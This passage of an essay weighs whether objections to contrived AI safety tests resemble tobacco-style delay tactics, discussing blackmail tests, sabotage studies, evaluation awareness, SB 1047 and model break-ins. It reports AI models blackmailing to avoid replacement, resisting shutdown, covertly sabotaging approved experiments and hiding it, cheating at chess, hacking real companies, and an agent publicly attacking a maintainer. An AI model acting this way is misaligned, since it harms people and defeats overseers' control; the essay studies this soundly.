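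The list also doesn't show how often honest organisations do the same things. Many fund universities, hold conferences and criticise studies they think are weak. These actions are therefore weak evidence of bad faith, much weaker than a threat to sue researchers for publishing.

How reliable the signs need to be depends on what people do with them. De Melo-Martín argues that even an unreliable sign can justify checking research more closely, since scientists are supposed to check everything and a mistake does little harm. Ignoring or banning the research would require much more confidence, because a mistake could suppress sound work, especially work by outsiders who challenge accepted methods.

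Legg and colleagues would rather change who controls research funding. Italy, California and Thailand have used levies on the drug, tobacco and alcohol industries to pay for independent research on their products. Under such a levy, Ethyl would have paid for research on lead without choosing who did it.

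## Whether objections to artificial AI tests follow the same course

Researchers test whether AI models will deceive people, sabotage work or break rules, and the results have often been alarming. Some people who discount these results want better experiments, because a model's misbehaviour in a contrived scenario may not show what it would do in real use. Others say that governments should not regulate AI until it has caused the kind of harm a law is meant to prevent. Many people hold only one of these views, so it would be unfair to treat evidence that one is used to delay regulation as evidence against the other.

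### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had AI models play an office assistant at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model found information showing that an engineer was going to take it offline and replace it, and was having an affair. Most models then threatened to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

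Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported that the researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. It added that current models generally preferred ethical ways when they had any. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic itself called "extremely contrived", a model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

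### The realism objection

The fullest statement of the objection is *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written by twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They compared research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The apes' trainers had noted down the most impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without asking how often such combinations would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

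Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming often repeats these mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes and leaving out control conditions. They argue against the blackmail test.

1. What a model does depends heavily on the situation described to it.
2. The researchers wrote the scenario to put strong pressure on the model and to rule out other ways of meeting its goal.
3. Nobody knows whether the same models would blackmail anyone in a less contrived situation.
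4. So the test tells us little about how often models will do such things in real use.

This is a good argument that we don't know the rate, but a critic who claimed the rate is close to zero would need separate evidence.

The critics also suggested simple controls. Researchers had reported that models told to finish a task at all costs sometimes avoided an instruction to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues proposed giving a model the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, where it is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about the dessert, the shutdown result probably reflects confusion about instructions more than resistance to being switched off.

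The critics did not reject every alarming result. In a study of models playing chess against a much stronger program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and the critics accepted that this was cheating. But they objected to counting an unexpected move as a hack, since it might just be a bad move.

One of the researchers behind the blackmail test welcomed the critique and agreed that any claim about how often models misbehave needs good controls. But the researcher denied that the team had disclosed the test's artificiality only in supplementary material, saying it was prominent in everything they published. The test was designed to look for failures in safety training rather than to measure their frequency. One counterexample, however odd the scenario, refutes the claim that a model always behaves as its developer specifies.

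I think both sides are right here, about different conclusions.

 Anthropic's researchers concluded that safety training does not reliably prevent such behaviour, and their test supports that. A reader who takes 96% as the chance that an office assistant will turn to blackmail has gone well beyond it. That chance depends on something the test did not measure:

blackmail attempts = number of sessions × share of sessions that corner the model in this way × rate of blackmail when cornered

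Suppose people run a billion sessions a year with AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. If one session in ten million resembles the scenario, a 96% rate means 96 attempts a year. If one in ten billion does, it means about one attempt a decade. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defended tests of this kind but also called for estimates of how likely such situations are in the real world.

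The pressure in these scenarios makes a rare behaviour common enough to study, much as a high dose does in an animal experiment. If a model did something harmful in one ordinary session in 100,000, a researcher would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. But a researcher who applies pressure must then extrapolate to ordinary conditions without knowing how the rate of the behaviour changes with the pressure. AI researchers have a big advantage over toxicologists here, because 300,000 sessions is a small number for a large AI company, whereas nobody could dose 300,000 mice to check one result. Researchers can also remove the pressure a step at a time and see when the blackmail stops. Summerfield and colleagues recommended something similar, varying how direct or conflicting the instructions are.

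The critics and the researcher who replied to them disagree more deeply about what a model's behaviour in a story shows about the model. The critics compared the model to an actor, who may play a gangster convincingly but isn't likely to hurt anyone offstage. The researcher accepted the comparison but pointed out that users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant. If that character resorts to blackmail under pressure, it matters little whether anything behind the character wants to.

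Summerfield and colleagues also rejected the suggestion that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They are right that the stakes should not change anyone's estimate of how likely scheming is, but the stakes can change what a government should do about a given estimate. A one-in-six chance that a chemical causes cancer, for example, may be enough to justify restricting it.

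### More realistic tests, and models that suspect them

Within about a year, some of the same researchers had partly met the objection. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in simulated workplaces. One of the five researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, where the critics had written their paper.

In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that its supervisors have approved. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models and published all 240 transcripts. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Kimi K2.6 secretly made an unauthorised change once. The other ten models did nothing covert in 200 runs, although many sometimes intervened openly without permission.

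Counts like these are much better evidence than a single striking transcript. But they come from few runs, so a model that never sabotaged anything in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 14%, by the arithmetic used earlier for mice. Lynch and colleagues warned against using the results to rank models. They had deliberately looked for failures and tailored some details to the models they were working with, so the rates do not show how often a real laboratory would have this problem.

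Safety researchers have their own reason to want realistic tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so an artificial scenario can make the model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but there were too few runs to tell whether its suspicion affected its behaviour.

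The figure was much higher in a later test of another model, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that in 96% of cases this model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. If a model like that behaves well, testers can't easily tell whether it would do the same when it didn't think it was being tested.

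The newer studies also address one of the criticisms from 2025. Summerfield and colleagues had objected that the evidence for evaluation awareness came from showing models a transcript and asking whether it was from a test. A model could sort transcripts without recognising its own situation, just as a program can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without detecting where its own computer is. In the study by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini was commenting on the scenario it was in.

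In the tobacco dispute, the people who complained most loudly that experiments were artificial usually wanted to dismiss alarming results. People who fear AI need tests to be realistic so that they can trust reassuring results. Making a simulated office more lifelike also puts nobody at risk, whereas better human evidence about benzene had to come from workers who had breathed it.

### Waiting for harm: California's SB 1047

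The demand to wait for observed harm was prominent in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, such as by helping someone create a new pathogen or shut down an electricity grid, and to take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found. The state's attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused such a catastrophe.

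In August the House Science Committee (2024) published a letter from Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill. Lofgren said there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence that AI was already causing discrimination and spreading misinformation. She added that the standard tests that developers would need did not yet exist, and urged the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

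A week later Lofgren and seven other members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, asking him to veto the bill. GovTech reported that their arguments seemed to echo those of Meta and of venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. Industry groups went further in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), calling the harms "entirely theoretical" and saying that nobody had ever misused such a model to cause mass casualties.

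That was true, but it was weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT had been available for about 21 months by then. If mass-casualty attacks using AI happened at random, 21 months without one would be compatible with a true average of up to 1.7 a year. There were other good reasons to think the rate was far lower, but the absence of attacks added little to them, and it was even weaker evidence about later, more capable models.

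Lofgren's point about missing tests was stronger, since it is hard for companies to comply with a law based on unwritten standards. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, answered that a federal agency had already drafted guidance, and that the largest developers had promised the White House and an international meeting in Seoul to do this sort of testing. He argued that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never passing any law. He also cited evidence other than actual casualties, including a biologist's expectation that advanced models would soon be able to create new pathogens.

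Wiener also listed several other AI bills before the legislature, on subjects such as deepfakes and discrimination, and said that a number of the technology companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of them. Lofgren had named those problems as real and demonstrated. If a company says it objects to SB 1047 because the harm is hypothetical, but also fights bills about harm that has already happened, a lack of evidence is probably not its main reason. It may have other respectable reasons, such as cost or bad drafting. Wiener was also defending his own bill and did not name the companies.

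Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. In the House Science Committee's *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated that rules on AI risk "should be based on empirical data". Much of what the bill required was testing that would have produced such data.

### The tobacco comparison

Five months later, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared arguments like these with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns against regulation. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they argued that people often call for more evidence as a pretext for delay. They quoted S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". "Always" is too strong, because the demand was reasonable for saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats but was not found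 to do so in people.

They also printed three statements with the subject removed and asked readers to match them to the debates over tobacco, climate change and AI. The statements sound alike, but this is poor evidence of a shared motive, because people with honest doubts often use the same words as people who are stalling. The AI statement said that current evidence did not justify a precaution. A nearly identical sentence in Lofgren's letter to Wiener was about models that anyone can download and modify. She had some support for that narrower claim, since a federal agency had recently recommended that the government monitor these models rather than restrict them.

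Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based AI policy as one group, or drawing conclusions from quotations out of context. The people they cite hold different views. Lofgren thought the evidence of AI discrimination was ample, but Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. Martin Casado, a partner in Andreessen's investment firm, wanted to keep existing rules until people understood how much risk AI adds beyond that of ordinary computers.

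Casper and his co-authors directed their sharpest criticism at seventeen academics who had written, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. The seventeen listed only university affiliations, but Casper and colleagues found that five had ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the group added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name those affiliations.

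Bommasani and colleagues should have disclosed their ties to AI developers from the start, because readers had to take their judgement partly on trust. But their article is a poor example of a demand to wait for observed harm, because it called for an early warning system that combined laboratory tests with monitoring of real use, so that society could prepare before anything terrible happened. They also called for more transparency from developers and suggested a register of capable models, either of which could burden the companies some of them worked with.

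In July 2025 Bommasani and many of the same colleagues wrote about the subject again, this time listing their ties to companies. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used inconclusive studies to delay regulation, and recommended that governments require major AI companies to publish more about their safety practices.

Several of them also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested after his veto. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence for policy includes simulations and adversarial tests as well as observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. They used tobacco as a historical case but said they were not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. They also noted growing evidence that models behave deceptively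 in tests, but acknowledged that the tests often differ a lot from the real world.

The disagreement about what to do now is smaller than the tobacco comparison suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what companies may do with their AI systems from procedural rules, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone such limits, but argue that it is a reason to adopt procedural rules at once, because those rules produce the missing evidence. This is a good answer to anyone who sincerely wants more data. They probably understate the burden of unnecessary paperwork when they call it negligible, since they did not measure it.

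Some evidence counts against a simple version of the tobacco comparison, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry control what regulators know. Companies could still influence regulators by funding research or lobbying in private, which the comments would not reveal.

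### Applying the six signs

The table applies the six signs of a delaying tactic to the critics at the UK AI Security Institute and to the opponents of SB 1047.

| Sign | Realism objection (Summerfield and colleagues) | Waiting for observed harm (opponents of SB 1047) |
|---|---|---|
| Private belief contradicts public statement | No known sign of this | Unknown for the companies, whose internal documents are mostly private |
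| Only harm to people could supply the evidence | No, better experiments could | Yes, for anyone who insists on actual mass casualties |
| No conditions stated in advance | They named the controls they wanted, but no result that would settle the matter | Lofgren asked for empirical data without saying how much |
| Harder on alarming results than reassuring ones | Partly, since they reviewed mostly alarming studies | Yes, where people treated the lack of disasters as reassuring |
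| Blocks or withholds the evidence | No, their institute tests models itself | Lawmakers had none to withhold, but companies control most of it |
| Refuses interim precautions | They did not discuss regulation | Mixed, since Lofgren supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers |

The realism objection looks like honest doubt. It came from government scientists with no product to sell, who said they wanted better research because they took the risks seriously. They suspected bias because many of the alarming papers, they wrote, came from a small, close-knit community already worried about AI. Possible bias is a reason to check those papers carefully, just as Fisher's tobacco money was a reason to check his statistics, but it doesn't show that any of the results are wrong.

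A company could still cite the comparison with apes as a reason to ignore every test, without offering to run the controls the critics asked for.

The demand to wait for mass casualties fits the pattern much better, whatever the motives of the people who made it. The proof it requires would exist only after the disaster that SB 1047 was supposed to prevent. In one way, it is worse than waiting for evidence about a chemical, because a few early cancer cases can reveal a danger before many more people get sick, but the first clear AI-assisted attack might kill thousands of people.

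AI companies most resemble the makers of leaded petrol and C8 in their control of the evidence. They hold the records of what their models do in real use and decide which outsiders may see them. In 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. A company in that position can truthfully say that nobody has shown its model misbehaving often in ordinary use, because only the company has the data that could show this.

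Unlike the chemical makers, AI companies publish many of the alarming results themselves. Anthropic reported that its own model blackmailed as often as any rival's, whereas DuPont did not tell its employees about the two babies with birth defects. This openness deserves credit, but a company chooses which of its tests to publish, and outsiders can't tell from those what it left out. An alarming result may even help the company by making its product look powerful.

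### When models broke into real systems

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems outside the tests while their cybersecurity skills were being tested. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

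Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

These incidents can be used to check whether objectors keep to the conditions they set earlier. By the standards Summerfield and colleagues set out in 2025, the break-ins are important but incomplete evidence. The victims were real, and nobody had designed the tests to make models attack outsiders. But breaking into computers was part of the task, so following instructions explains much of what the models did. Four incidents are also hard to interpret without knowing how many other runs had the same mistake and how often a model noticed and stopped. Objectors who ask for those figures now are applying the same standards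 as in 2025.

Critics could also fairly object that the models had been told the exercise was a simulation. This is a specific difference from ordinary use, and testers could check whether it matters by repeating the exercise on a sealed copy of real systems without telling the models that it is a test. An objector who accepts that experiment in advance is behaving as Peacock did with his chickens. But dismissing the incidents only because they happened during testing doesn't explain why that would make a real break-in uninformative.

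Testers who worry about evaluation awareness usually fear that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. In these incidents, however, the models treated a real situation as a test and behaved badly. Both problems could become more common if models come to suspect tests even in ordinary use.

Lofgren and NetChoice, who opposed SB 1047, had written about mass casualties. Nobody died in the break-ins, so they could consistently say that their condition remains unmet. But the bill also covered cyberattacks on things like banks and electricity grids, and anyone who called such dangers entirely theoretical in 2024 now has to explain why models breaking into real companies doesn't make them less theoretical. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed the most useful way to settle such questions, which was to plan in advance how to respond to particular capabilities and harms. They did not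 fill in the plan in 2024, so it can't be used to judge whether a break-in of this kind should have led to new rules.

At least one incident happened outside any test. Lynch and colleagues describe an AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used software package. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack to pressure him to accept it. This resembles the blackmail scenario more closely than its critics might have expected. But it is a single case, and outsiders would need to see the agent's instructions to judge how much of the behaviour came from the model and how much from its owner.

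A government investigation may produce better evidence about what companies believed. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

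As with tobacco, any revealing documents could take years to become public, because the Commission may keep what it collects confidential unless it brings a case. If released, they could show whether either company privately believed its models were more dangerous than it told the public, or privately dismissed the risks it warned about. They would not show whether Lofgren or the critics at the UK AI Security Institute were sincere.
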